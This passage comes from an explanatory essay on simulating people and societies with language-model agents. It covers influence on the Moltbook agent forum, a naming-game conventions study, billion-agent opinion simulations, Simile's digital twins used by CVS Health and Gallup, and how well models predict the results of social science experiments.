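The second test compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on another agent's post. If the exchange had influenced the agent, its later posts should have resembled that post more. Again, they shifted no more toward that post than toward posts from the same day that the agent had never commented on.

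No lasting leaders emerged either. For each day, the researchers mapped which agents had commented on which others and ranked them with PageRank, the method Google first used for web pages. It ranks an agent highly if other highly ranked agents pay attention to it. A few agents stood out each day, but they were different from one day to the next. The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to name influential users or notable posts. Only 15 got any reply, and only one drew recommendations that referred to real accounts or posts, and these disagreed with one another. The researchers attribute this to the society's lack of a shared memory, which they say size and constant interaction do not create.

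These results are good evidence that the agents didn't influence one another over two weeks, but weaker evidence that they differ from human society. The comparisons are with shuffled votes and random posts rather than with people on a similar forum, and many people on Reddit would probably also write much the same things after leaving a comment. Thirty posts went unanswered, but that isn't evidence of disagreement. The researchers also assume that no humans took part, which Ning Li's work contradicts. And a script that posts advertisements won't change its subject in response to other agents.

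Other work points to a difference from human networks, though. Ning Li found that when one agent commented on another's posts, the second reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20 to 30% in typical human networks. *When Agents Talk* (2026), which catalogues 74 kinds of malicious activity on Moltbook, cites several studies that compare the site with Reddit or describe its conversations as unlike human ones. It also cites a study in which explosive early growth was followed by spam and declining engagement. Meta bought the site in March, according to a Reuters report that *Form Without Function* (2026) cites.

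An earlier study, *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* (He, Wallis and colleagues, 2024), gives a more hopeful picture. It examined 33,299 chatbots on a simulated social network and found that communities formed around a common language and, among the English-speaking bots, around similar content. Its first author works for Artificial Societies, a company with a commercial interest in such results. But the finding is compatible with the Moltbook findings, because similar agents can cluster without changing one another's views, just as the pieces in Schelling's model clustered by moving rather than by changing colour.

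### Twenty-four agents choose a letter

Moltbook is too messy to show what causes what. A much smaller experiment in *Science Advances* shows more clearly how agents influence one another. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game, which researchers have long used to study how people come to share a word or a greeting without anyone deciding on it.

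In each turn, the program picks two agents at random and shows both the same ten letters in different orders. Each agent chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. An agent sees only the results of its own last five turns. Nothing in the instructions indicates that it belongs to a group, so it has no reason to seek a common letter for everyone.

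The groups settled on one letter anyway. With three of the four language models tested, nearly every pair was choosing the same letter by the fifteenth round. The oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

Some letters won far more often than others over many games, even though all were equally good. This can happen even when the model shows no clear initial preference. Ashery and colleagues limited the choice to two letters, Q and M, and asked Llama 3.1 for its first choice 10,000 times. It chose M 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from a coin toss. Yet groups of Llama 3.1 agents tended to agree on M.

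The bias comes from how agents respond to a mixed history. After a match they almost always keep their letter, and after a mismatch they almost always switch, which favours neither letter. But an agent that played M against Q, then Q against M, chooses M next 85% of the time. An agent that played Q against M, then M against Q, would choose Q equally often if there were no bias, but does so only 45% of the time. By the third turn, agents choose M 56% of the time.

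A group then magnifies the difference. If two agents each choose M with probability 0.563, they both choose M with probability 0.563² = 0.317 and both choose Q with probability 0.437² = 0.191. M accounts for 62% of the matches, and because agents keep a letter that has just matched, M's advantage grows on later turns. Interviewing each agent separately before the game would have revealed nothing wrong with any of them.

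The researchers also tested how firmly a group holds its convention by taking groups that had already agreed on one letter and adding committed agents that always played the other. The whole group switched only when the number of committed agents passed a threshold. It took more of them to overturn the letter that the group was biased towards, and one group of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the letter it favoured less without any committed agents.

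In laboratory experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% is enough to overturn a convention. Among the agents, the critical share ranged from 2% with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2. The conditions differed somewhat, since the Llama 3 groups had 48 members and remembered only three turns. Even so, a campaigner who used such agents to estimate how many dedicated supporters it takes to change a public habit might conclude that 2% was enough or that 67% were needed, depending on the model. Ashery and colleagues say they are studying the agents themselves, not using them as stand-ins for people. They also call for experiments to test whether human groups develop the same kind of hidden bias.

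Agents clearly influenced one another in the naming game, as they did in Smallville, but apparently not on Moltbook. The difference is probably due to design. The naming game shows each agent its last few encounters and rewards agreement, and Smallville's program retrieves old conversations whenever they are relevant. On Moltbook, an agent can learn from votes only if its software shows it the votes and saves them. The designer therefore largely decides how much these agents affect each other, perhaps without noticing. In a simulation of a real society, agents would have to affect each other as much as people do.

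### How researchers reached a billion

Simulations with billions of agents are older than language models. *A Distributed Platform for Global-Scale Agent-Based Models of Disease Transmission* (Parker and Epstein, 2011) describes a system that can simulate an outbreak among several billion agents. The system in Parker's earlier *A Flexible Large Scale Distributed Agent Based Epidemic Model* handled several hundred million.

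Simulating an epidemic at this scale is practical because each agent needs only a state of health, some contacts and a rule for passing on the infection. If that takes 50 bytes, eight billion agents fit into 400 gigabytes, which a group of computers can hold in memory. Dividing the agents among computers is difficult because an agent on one may infect an agent on another. The designers therefore keep messages between machines efficient and synchronise the machines periodically. This loses little accuracy if an infected agent takes a day or more to become contagious, because a message can then arrive an hour late without changing the outcome.

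Such agents have no opinions and can't read the news. That doesn't matter when modelling who catches influenza from whom on an ordinary commute, but it does when people stay at home because they have heard of the outbreak, or refuse a vaccine because a neighbour did.

Guan and colleagues simulated a billion agents with opinions by taking the language model out of the final simulation. Each agent agrees with, disagrees with or is neutral on a single statement, such as that AI automation will lead to mass unemployment. The agents' descriptions come from the World Values Survey, a survey of people's attitudes in many countries. About 100,000 agents share each description, because there are only 10,000 of them. The best-connected fifth of the agents are influencers, who talk to the other 800 million and never change their own opinions.

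The outcome of a conversation depends only on the two agents' descriptions and their two opinions, which allows

10,000 × 10,000 × 3 × 3 = 900 million

different conversations. The team had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash act out about 400,000 of them for each statement. They trained a small neural network to imitate the outcomes and used it to fill in a table of all 900 million in advance. During the simulation, the program just looks up the result. If each of Gemini's conversations took 500 tokens, the language model's share of the work would cost about $20 at ten cents per million tokens, whereas a day in which eight billion agents thought for themselves would cost $80 million.

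An agent in this society therefore says nothing and remembers only its current opinion. The simulation lasts 100 rounds, and 1% of the influencers speak in each, so an influencer speaks about once in the whole run.

The outcome depended heavily on the plausibility Gemini assigns to a statement. In one set of runs, the team made half the influencers agree with a statement and left the other half neutral. The population then moved towards agreeing that short videos shorten attention spans, but towards rejecting the claim that the Earth is flat. These responses may be too sensible for a simulation of how false beliefs spread, since real people have joined flat-Earth groups.

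Across five repeats of the billion-agent simulation, the share of agents holding each opinion varied by less than one part in ten thousand. This consistency comes from the enormous number of agents and is not evidence of accuracy. When the team had Gemini use Chinese instead of French to act out the conversations about short videos, the share of conversations that changed a listener's mind rose from 25% to 30%, and the two populations visibly diverged.

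Guan and colleagues tested the small network against Gemini. In a trial with 10,000 agents, the trajectories were similar however many of the conversations the network handled. But the team did not compare the spread of opinions with any real population, and it presents the results as hypotheses for researchers to examine, "not as evidence about real societies on their own".

### From accurate individuals to an accurate society

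Training the small network also gave Guan and colleagues a direct test of whether accurate predictions of individuals add up to an accurate total. They saved the network at ten stages of training and scored each version on how well it predicted single conversations about a city on Mars, and on how closely its overall share of conversations that changed a listener's opinion matched Gemini's. The version that was best at single conversations scored 0.843 out of 1 on them, but its overall share was off by 7.1 percentage points. A later version scored 0.835 and was off by only 2.5 points.

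A model can be worse at predicting individuals and still give a better total, because its errors can cancel. Suppose that 30 out of 100 conversations really change a mind. A model that misses ten of those changes and makes no other mistakes predicts 20. A model that misses ten and also predicts ten false ones makes twice as many mistakes, but its total is 30. When agents share a bias, such as Smallville's politeness, their errors are more like the first model's and tend not to cancel.

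Interaction can also turn a small shared error into a very large one. For example, a rumour might start with 1,000 believers, and each believer tells ten others. If real listeners believe it 9% of the time, each believer produces 0.9 new ones on average, and the 20th round of retelling adds about 120 believers. If simulated agents believe it 11% of the time, that error of two percentage points makes the rumour grow instead of dying out, and the 20th round adds about 6,700.

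A society depends on who is connected to whom, so simulating each individual perfectly would not be enough. Guan and colleagues show this in a smaller experiment, in which a language model updated the opinions of 1,000 agents as they interacted over 20 simulated days. The agents started with random views, and the researchers changed only the network. In three sparse networks, where agents averaged about six links or fewer, supporters and sceptics stayed about equally common, at 33 to 39% each. In three dense networks, where agents averaged about 54 links, sceptics grew to between 49 and 64% and supporters shrank to between 5 and 16%. One of the dense networks came from real friendships on the streaming site Twitch. The billion-agent society used a sparse network, with about six links per agent, so a denser one might well have produced a different result.

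This is a serious gap in Park's plan, because people telling their life story in two hours name only a few of those who influence them. Researchers would have to invent most of the friendships in a simulation, whether it covered a sample or all eight billion people.

Simulating individuals accurately is therefore not enough to simulate a society accurately, and it isn't always necessary. An epidemic model can leave out nearly everything about a person and still be useful if it includes the few things that determine who infects whom.

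None of these studies built a society of digital twins and compared it with the same people interacting. The naming game would be an easy place to start, since people have already played it in laboratories. A researcher could interview 24 people, build a twin of each, and have both groups play many times. If the twins agreed on the same letters as often as the people did, and gave in to a committed minority of the same size, that would be the first real evidence that digital twins remain accurate when they interact.

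## Simulated panels at CVS Health and Gallup

Companies are already using simulated people without that evidence. CVS Health, which runs one of the largest American pharmacy chains and sells health insurance, has used Simile's twins since 2025 to choose messages, test digital products and study why patients stop taking their medicine. The polling company Gallup is testing the same technology on members of its own panel. Both companies mostly question the twins one at a time, so the Stanford study is much more relevant to their work than Smallville is.

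### From a population to an answer

Park told Sequoia Capital that Srikant Narasimhan, who runs customer insights at CVS, had read the study of a thousand Americans and wanted to bring the method to his company. Narasimhan's cousin knew Park, and that connection helped make CVS a customer.

A project starts much as it would with a polling company. The customer names the people it wants to hear from, such as patients on long-term medication, and Simile works with Gallup or another supplier to find them. Those who agree are paid to give Simile their data. Some of it comes from a short automated interview and some from ordinary survey questions, which Park considers the more efficient way to collect facts and opinions. Simile builds agents from the data and loads them into a web interface.

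After that, the customer can work alone. Someone at CVS selects a group, such as Spanish-speaking caregivers in Texas who have left the pharmacy's loyalty programme, and supplies a list of questions, two versions of a message or a link to a website. In IT Brew's *How CVS Health is exploring digital twin technology* (2026), Narasimhan says a compact study now takes 15 to 30 minutes. Recruiting people, running focus groups and following up used to take four to six weeks.

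Simile charges partly by the number of agents. "The larger the panel, the higher the price," Park said in a New York Times article reprinted as The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026). This gives Simile a reason to sell more agents than most questions need. Some questions do need a large panel, though, because a filter as narrow as the Texan one would leave almost nobody in a panel of a thousand.

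### Medicines and pets

The fullest account of the work is CVS Health's white paper *The Flight Simulator for Management*, by Narasimhan. Earlier research at CVS had linked patients' experience to whether they keep taking their medicine, but hadn't shown which parts of the experience matter most. The researchers first checked that the twins reproduced known patterns. Then they ran a MaxDiff exercise, in which a respondent sees a few items at a time and picks the most and least important, so nobody can answer that everything is important.

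Trust in the pharmacy and confidence that it handles medicines correctly came first, followed by conveniences such as easy refills. When the researchers questioned twins of patients who weren't taking their medicine as prescribed, the answers included confusing instructions, anxiety about when to refill and bad experiences with the service.

Before launching a pet prescription service, the team used the twins to find four insights about pet owners, turned these into six concepts and tested them. This took three days instead of two or three months. The team also used the twins to combine about 50 past studies and decide which questions deserved new fieldwork.

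The findings are sensible, which makes it hard to tell how much the twins contributed. A general chatbot asked why people skip their medicine would probably also list distrust, confusion and inconvenience. CVS does not compare the twins' ranking with one from a model that has no data on its patients. It also does not report whether more people filled their prescriptions after it acted on the results.

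Narasimhan said in Fierce Healthcare's *A look at how CVS is leaning on 'agentic twins'* that the prospect of troublesome refills stopped some patients from starting treatment. CVS could easily test this finding by simplifying refills at randomly chosen pharmacies and comparing the number of first prescriptions there with the number at its other pharmacies.

CVS is still a long way from simulating a society. Narasimhan describes four stages: asking twins for single answers, having them use a service over days or weeks, letting them talk to each other, and placing them in a market with competitors. CVS has worked mainly on the first two. It has begun to simulate service conversations and plans to try simulating markets in the coming year.

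Newer clients also have modest questions. Simile is helping Walt Disney World study how guests plan a visit, down to the names and descriptions of products, according to a November 2026 article reprinted in Simplify's company profile, *Simile*.

### How many twins, and of whom

The Star and The Next Web report that CVS asked 400,000 twins its question about medicines. But CVS says 400,000 is the number of participants whose responses went into the system. IT Brew reports over 100,000 twins.

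The figures that CVS gives closely match those of SocSci210, a public research dataset. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compiled the dataset from the results of published experiments. Park and Bernstein are two of the paper's four authors.

| | CVS Health's figures | SocSci210 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 2.9 million | 2.9 million |
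| Participants | more than 400,000 | 400,491 |
| Scenarios or experiments | more than 200 | 210 |

CVS credits its figures to its own analytics department, and Narasimhan told IT Brew that the responses came from interviews moderated by an AI. But three matching numbers are unlikely to be a coincidence. Perhaps the white paper counts data that Simile used to train a model, and CVS interviewed its own customers separately. Park told Latent Space that Simile doesn't sell the model it trained on published experiments, though it could still use the data in another model.

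The participants in SocSci210 are members of the American public who answered about seven questions each. The dataset records their demographics but not their life stories or prescriptions. Twins built from it would resemble Stanford's demographic twins, which predicted answers hardly better than guessing the most common one. The data could still help a model learn how people in general react, but it would not justify CVS Health's claim that its simulations are "grounded representations of real customers".

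### Gallup's thousand interviews

The Gallup Panel has about 100,000 members, according to Gallup (2025), and people can't volunteer for it. Gallup selects members at random, so it can calculate a margin of error from each person's chance of being selected.

From autumn 2025, about 1,000 members gave in-depth interviews, which were used to build a first set of agents. Marlar and Ritter report in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* that the agents' overall answers were close enough to people's to justify further work, particularly on questions related to the interview topics. They give no figures but promise to publish the results.

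Gallup and Simile are now building agents for other subjects. Gallup wants to measure how much accuracy falls as questions get further from what the interviews covered, how much each extra piece of information helps, and how quickly agents go out of date. It will also check whether the agents reproduce known differences between demographic groups and work with different question formats.

Gallup says it won't use simulated answers in its published estimates or in place of real people in its tracking research, and will never present them as human responses. It sees more potential in using them to test questionnaires and gauge reactions before a full study. Simile was less cautious. In February 2026 its home page invited customers to join a waiting list for a platform anchored in Gallup's panel and described the platform as "transparent, replicable, and empirically validated".

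A simulated poll has no ordinary margin of error, even when its agents are based on a random sample of people. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people has a margin of about three percentage points. A poll of 1,000 agents built from those people has the same sampling error plus the agents' own mistakes, which the usual formula doesn't include. YouGov, a pollster with its own digital twin product, warns that nobody can assign a margin of error to synthetic answers that lack a robust data model. In its product, real panel members check the simulated results.

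### From 85% to 99%

CVS Health says that in internal tests its simulations agreed with known findings up to 95% of the time. In March, Narasimhan gave IT Brew a range of 85 to 95% compared with traditional studies. By July, Simile's head of product, Mihika Kapoor, was quoting 85 to 99%, depending on the scenario and the population. The introduction to the Latent Space interview describes this as accuracy "vs human focus groups". That comparison is odd because a focus group is a discussion among a handful of people and doesn't usually produce percentages that a simulation could match.

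Nobody quoting these figures defined accuracy, and several calculations could produce 85%. It could be normalised accuracy, as in the Stanford study, or the share of past findings that the twins reproduced. For a finding such as which of two messages did better, tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time. The figure could also measure how closely the twins' totals match people's. Park's threshold for a good match is a total variation distance of 0.15, and subtracting that from 1 gives 85%.

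Matching totals are weak evidence that individual twins are accurate. Suppose that 60% of customers like a new label and 60% of the twins, chosen at random, do too. The totals match, yet a twin agrees with its own customer only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. CVS could use such twins to estimate demand for the label but not to decide which customers to write to.

If the figures compare totals, 99% must be a best result rather than a typical one. When two random samples of 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question that divides the public evenly, their results differ by 1.8 points on average, so one human survey would predict the other with about 98% accuracy. Twins could beat that against a survey of this size only by luck or on questions where nearly everyone agrees.

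CVS's tests may also be too easy. The company calibrates its twins with past surveys and the results of earlier experiments, then reports that they reproduce known results. Unless it held back the studies used for testing, some of the agreement comes from calibrating the twins with the same results they are tested on. CVS says the twins have also predicted the direction and relative size of new results before fieldwork, which is a much better test, but it publishes no figures.

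Outsiders can't check any of this without the questions and both sets of answers. Artificial Societies, a competitor, says it knew of no published validation of Simile's commercial product on client work as of July 2026. It has an interest in saying so, but CVS isn't neutral either, because its venture capital arm has invested in Simile. Artificial Societies claims its own product matches the distributions of 1,000 real surveys with 86% accuracy, against a ceiling of 91% for repeating surveys with people. This, too, is a company's own test, but the ceiling gives buyers something to compare the score with.

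The claim about earnings calls is more concrete. YesPress quotes Park saying that Simile predicted eight out of ten questions on one recent call. TBPN Digest's *Simile raises $100M from Index to build society-scale AI simulations* (2026), a summary of another interview, presents this as an average. If the figure comes from a single call, the true success rate could be from about 44% to 97%. The result also depends on how many questions Simile predicted and how loosely it matched them to the ones analysts asked. Analysts ask about profit margins and the outlook on nearly every call, so a list of 50 predictions would match many of their questions. Outsiders could check the claim only if Simile published its list before a call.

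Park may also have exaggerated the gap between Simile and general-purpose models. He told Latent Space that customers get excited when Simile can raise those models' score for the general population from between 50 and 60% to 85%. Stanford's demographic twins, which ran on general-purpose models, also matched 56 to 60% of answers in raw accuracy, but they score 71 to 77% on the normalised scale behind Park's usual 85%. If he was comparing a raw figure with a normalised one, he made the gap look two or three times too large. A general-purpose model that had read people's interviews scored 88%, so much of the improvement may come from the data rather than from Simile's own model.

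Academic researchers have started to test models on a shared benchmark. Hu, Baumann and colleagues, in *SimBench*, describe existing evaluations as piecemeal and their results as impossible to compare. They combined 20 datasets of human responses, ranging from moral decisions to economic choices, to test how well language models predict the spread of answers within a group. The models struggled most with religious and ideological groups. Models that scored higher on a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning also tended to simulate people better, with a correlation of 0.94. At least for groups, that counts against Park's view that general models have stopped getting much better at imitating people. Simile could run its own model on the same benchmark.

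CVS wants the industry to attach a confidence score to every simulated result, much as scientists report p-values. It already calculates one, partly from past performance and partly from the probabilities that the language model assigns to its own output. But the model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. A score of 90% would be informative only if nine out of ten results with that score matched what real people told CVS.

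### A voice in the room

Park's best argument for simulated panels is that companies rarely consult the people affected by their decisions. He told Latent Space that reaching them is slow and expensive, and that nobody would answer a thousand survey questions for one company. He argues that twins could bring people's views into every decision someone makes for them. Narasimhan told Fierce Healthcare that a traditional researcher reaches a customer once or twice, usually after the fact, whereas "I now have you with us the whole time".

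Without twins, some patients would not be asked for their views at all. CVS uses twins to study people with weakened immune systems, who are hard to recruit, and to explore questions that would make patients relive a bad experience or admit to something they are ashamed of. A rough idea of these patients' views is better than none, as long as decision-makers remember it is rough.

But a real patient could also refuse to answer, object that the question misses the point, or move to another pharmacy, while a twin answers whatever CVS asks. If the patient changes their mind after a neighbour reacts badly to a drug, the twin's answers stay the same until somebody collects new data.

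Narasimhan's team at CVS also supervises how people prompt the twins. He told IT Brew that someone who didn't understand the twins could steer their answers, just as one could with human respondents. The precaution is sensible, but the people behind the twins don't know what the twins were asked, so they can't complain, as human respondents can, about leading questions or misrepresented answers.

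CVS Health (2026) says that simulations "don't replace real-world research" but help the company choose what to test on real people. The twins' results can still determine which ideas patients ever see. Suppose a team has 100 ideas, ten of which patients would welcome, and the twins predict patients' response to each idea correctly 85% of the time. On average, 8.5 good ideas and 13.5 bad ones pass, so the team tests 22 ideas instead of 100.

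That is a large saving, but the team also discards one or two good ideas and will probably never find out that they were good. If the twins of a religious minority are right only 60% of the time, the team discards four of the ten ideas that members of that minority would have welcomed. Narasimhan says his team investigates results that differ from what it expected, but a wrong answer that sounds plausible would not prompt an investigation.

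### What people agree to

Park told Latent Space that the people Simile recruits know they are joining a community to share data and to "have themselves represented in different forms". Because Simile reuses its agents, one built from a person's interview for a pharmacy study could also answer questions about cars or a bank's app. Whether that person really consented to the other uses depends on how clearly the invitation explained them.

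Other companies set stricter limits. Under its *Research Participation Agreement*, Conveo pays participants per interview and lets them withdraw at any time, then takes down their recordings within 30 days. It also promises never to build an AI that presents itself as the participant, which seems to rule out a digital twin.

Withdrawal is simple if the twin is just a transcript in a prompt, because the company can delete the transcript. It is much harder once the company has trained a model on the person's answers, as Simile does, because each answer slightly changes numbers throughout the model. The only sure way to remove one person's influence is to retrain the model without their answers. Marlar and Ritter do not say whether Gallup's members can withdraw their agents.

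According to The Star, Simile designed its core model using the two-hour interviews with 1,000 people. The Stanford team says its participants agreed only to academic use, so it is unclear what the company was free to take from that study. If CVS's figures come from SocSci210, the 400,000 people who took part in its social science experiments probably never expected their answers to help a pharmacy chain.

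Ricardo Mayerhofer, a co-founder of the digital twin company Hopara, told IT Brew that a company could also use a twin to infer things the real person never disclosed, such as their future plans or weaknesses. The company could learn something private without asking, and the person can't correct a wrong inference because they don't know it exists.

A simulation of everyone would include billions of people who never agreed to take part. Park said in October 2026 that Simile's partners give it data from more than 40 million people, according to a Business Insider article that Simplify reprints. In July, The Star had put the number at a few million. Most of the simulated people would still be estimates, and refusing to take part would do little to prevent someone from being simulated. If enough of a woman's neighbours and colleagues agree to take part, a model may be able to predict much of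 what she would say without having a file in her name that could be deleted.

The harm depends largely on whether anyone connects the estimate to her. An estimate that 40% of women in their fifties in Ohio would switch pharmacies is ordinary market research, and nobody expects to be asked for permission. Calibrating agents with customer records is more intrusive, because each record belongs to a particular person. CVS says it does this only with consent. No company could get consent from eight billion people, and if Simile included only those who gave it, it would have a very large panel of volunteers rather than a simulation of all humanity.

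## Predicting the results of social science experiments

Kolluri and colleagues built SocSci210, the dataset whose totals match CVS's, so that social scientists could simulate an experiment before paying for it. A team that wants to know whether a message reduces hostility between political parties might recruit two thousand people, show the message to a random half and compare the two groups' answers. The treatment effect is the average answer of those who saw the message minus the average answer of those who didn't.

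Social science experiments take months, so most ideas are never tested. If simulated participants showed the same effects as real ones, a research team could try hundreds of wordings in an afternoon and spend its budget testing the best few on people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes more ambitious hopes, such as questioning simulated people from the past or running versions of the Stanford Prison experiment that would be too harmful to try on real people.

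### A model trained on 170 experiments

The experiments in SocSci210 come from a US National Science Foundation programme that runs researchers' studies on nationally representative samples of Americans. Kolluri and colleagues found 321 distinct studies in its public archive. An AI agent read each study's files and wrote code to turn the data into plain text. This worked for 210 studies, which yielded the dataset's 2.9 million answers. The team chose not to correct anything by hand. They counted a conversion as successful if the code ran and its output wasn't empty, so some answers may be attached to the wrong question or condition.

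Each item combines a person's demographics, what they read or saw, a question and their answer. In one, a very conservative participant reads about a $40,000 electric Hyundai and rates their first reaction as 1 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The team started with Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained it to assign a higher probability to the person's real answer, based on everything else in the item. The model went through all the data from 170 studies once, and the team held out the other 40 studies for testing.

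The test uses Wasserstein distance to measure how far the simulated answers are from the real ones. Park's total variation distance counts how many simulated people would have to change their answers, and Wasserstein distance also accounts for how much they would have to change them. The researchers rescale all answers to run from 0 to 1, so if every simulated answer on a seven-point scale is one point too high, the distance is 1/6, or 0.167. They calculate the distance for each combination of condition and question, then average within and across studies.

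| Source of the answers | Distance from people's answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B before training | 0.205 |
| Answers spread evenly over the scale | 0.203 |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 |
| GPT-4o, shown five people's answers to a similar question | 0.161 |
| Qwen2.5-14B after training | 0.151 |
| Random samples of the real answers | 0.125 |

Training therefore brought the model's answers 26% closer to people's, and made them 13% closer than GPT-4o's. (In the abstract that Kolluri and colleagues published in the conference proceedings, the gains are 36% and 15%.) Both comparisons make the model look somewhat better than it is. The untrained model did no better than answers spread evenly over the scale, and the lead over GPT-4o shrinks to 6% when GPT-4o gets a few examples.

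A distance of 0.151 is still large, equal to nine-tenths of a point on a seven-point scale or 15 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. The last row of the table is meant to show how close any model could get, since another sample of people would also answer a little differently. By that standard, the trained model is fairly close to human data.

But 0.125 looks too high. The expected distance between a random sample of *n* answers and the full set it came from can't exceed 0.5 ÷ √*n*, so a distance of 0.125 implies samples of about 16 answers or fewer. SocSci210 has on average about 480 answers per combination of condition and question, which would put the limit at 0.023. In another test, a smaller trained model scored 0.063, below the supposed human limit of 0.090, which also suggests that these limits are too high. Unless the test studies had very small groups, the model is much further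 from human data than the table implies.

Training helped most in that other test, where the smaller model had seen three-quarters of a study's conditions and had to predict the rest. Its distance fell by 71%, from 0.219 to 0.063. A researcher who has tested 20 messages on people could expect much better predictions for the next five than someone starting on a new subject.

Training made the 14-billion-parameter model slightly worse at predicting individuals, but this isn't necessarily a fault. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of ten men with the same demographics, of whom five answer 0, two answer 1 and three answer 2. A model that always guesses 1 misrepresents the group but is off by only 0.8 on average, while a model that gives each answer as often as the men do is off by 0.92.

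None of these scores measures a treatment effect. If simulated support is 15 points too high both with and without a message, the estimated effect is still exactly right. If it is three points too high with the message and three points too low without it, the distance is only 0.03, but a message that actually lowers support by four points appears to raise it by two.

### Predicting effects directly

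*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested how well GPT-4 could predict treatment effects. GPT-4 simulated how representative samples of Americans would respond to the materials from 70 survey experiments, which had involved 105,165 real participants. Across 476 treatment effects, the correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.85, at least as good as human forecasters achieved. Robb Willer, one of the four researchers, now holds equity in Simile.

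GPT-4 could have done well by reproducing published results from its training data. To check this, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, the version of the study that later appeared in Nature, separately analyzes experiments that nobody had published or posted by the date GPT-4's training data ended. The correlation stayed high for these experiments, which is good evidence that the model wasn't simply reproducing their results. Its training data may still have included similar earlier experiments, which a human forecaster would also know about.

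The same paper includes a harder test with 15 megastudies, large trials that compare many interventions. Across their 606 effects, the correlation was lower but comparable to that of expert forecasters. Steve Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology's economics school, notes in a commentary that GPT-4 estimated effects at around twice their real size, and that combining its predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone.

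Results from other experiments are more mixed. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4's predictions for one large study of emotions and gender had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual results, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) covers roughly 300 published field experiments, in which people make real choices in everyday settings instead of answering surveys. GPT-4 picked the right outcome about 78% of the time, according to *Simulating Public Opinion*, but did worse on studies about gender or studies conducted outside the West.

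A replication of more than 150 psychology and management experiments gives more reason for caution. *The AI interviewer* reports that GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where an effect depends on another factor, such as the participant's age. Hullman and colleagues add that simulated and human effect sizes had a correlation of only about 0.5. They also report that the share of main effects reproduced fell from 77% to 42% for socially sensitive topics such as race.

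### Why the order can be right and the sizes wrong

A correlation doesn't measure whether predictions are the right size. If five messages shift opinion by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points and a model predicts 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though every prediction is double the actual shift.

The exaggeration varies too much for researchers to correct it by dividing every prediction by the same number. Kolluri and colleagues put the overestimates in earlier research at two to ten times. A team that doesn't know the right divisor can waste a whole study by recruiting too few people. If it recruits enough for an 80% chance of detecting the predicted effect, but the real effect is half as large, the chance of detecting the real effect is only 29%.

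The correlation also depends on which experiments are in the collection. If the real effects have variance *V* and the prediction errors, unrelated to the effects, have variance *E*, then

correlation = √(*V* ÷ (*V* + *E*))

Suppose the real effects in a varied archive have a standard deviation of 5 points. A correlation of 0.85 then implies errors with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. If the same model makes errors of the same size on a set of similar messages, whose effects have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the correlation drops to 0.54. This may partly explain why GPT-4 did less well on the megastudies. The drop also matters in practice, because researchers usually want to choose between similar versions of one idea and rarely need help telling a strong intervention from a useless one.

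### Realistic answers with inaccurate effects

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects in social science experiments* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested whether more realistic answers lead to more accurate estimates of treatment effects. Li and Ji used a trial in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 climate messages or exercises, or none. They gave three small, older models each participant's profile and had them answer as that person on climate beliefs, support for policies and a measure of environmental action.

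The models' answers were off by 24 to 26 points out of 100, while ordinary regressions trained on human data were off by 23 or 24. The models' estimates of the experiments' effects were off by about 9 points, more than twice the regressions' error. Across countries, the correlation between errors in answers and errors in effects was 0.10, so a model that closely matched people's answers in a country was hardly more likely to get the effects there right.

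Choosing the most realistic prompt usually made predictions of an experiment's effects less accurate. Li and Ji compared how well prompts reproduced the answers of people who had received no message, as a researcher would have to do before an experiment. The best prompt showed the model answers by similar people. Using it to predict effects increased the error in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude's predictions of environmental action, the error rose from 8 points to 44.

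Another prompt had the model reason from a psychological theory in which values lead to beliefs and beliefs to action. It produced the most accurate predictions of effects, with errors of 5 to 6 points, but made the simulated people far too consistent. The correlation between belief in climate change and environmental action was only 0.11 among human participants, compared with 0.75 for one model using this prompt.

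Li and Ji also rewrote three of the interventions to remove or reverse their arguments. Predicted beliefs and policy support mostly shifted in the expected direction, but predicted action followed no consistent pattern. The models had apparently learned the correlation between caring about the climate and acting on it, but not what causes people to act.

Larger and more recent models might do better, but the Stanford twins exaggerated effects more after a switch to a newer model. Li and Ji's main point also applies to any model, including one trained on SocSci210. A model can match people's answers closely and still mispredict effects, so researchers who want to know about effects have to check them directly.

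### Screening ideas before a human study

The least risky use is to simulate many versions of a study and run only the most promising on people. A wrong prediction can then waste some time or make researchers miss a good idea, but it doesn't put a false finding into a journal.

How researchers choose which simulated versions to test on people matters a great deal. In the replication of psychology and management studies, statistical significance in the simulation barely separated effects that were significant in people from those that were not. Hullman and colleagues report that simulations reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but also gave significant results for up to 83% of those that had not been significant in people. If 10 of 100 versions work and a researcher keeps every one with a significant simulated effect, about 8 good versions and 75 bad ones pass at those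 rates. About 10% of the versions that go on to human testing are then good, the same share as before the simulation.

Ranking works better. If predictions and effects follow bell curves, a model whose predictions have a 0.85 correlation with the actual effects picks the better of two messages 82% of the time. At 0.54, the correlation for similar messages in the example above, it picks the better one 68% of the time. Hullman and colleagues warn that such rankings are coarser than they look, and small effects are the hardest. In one set of four simulated experiments, the model got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right, and both mistakes involved smaller effects.

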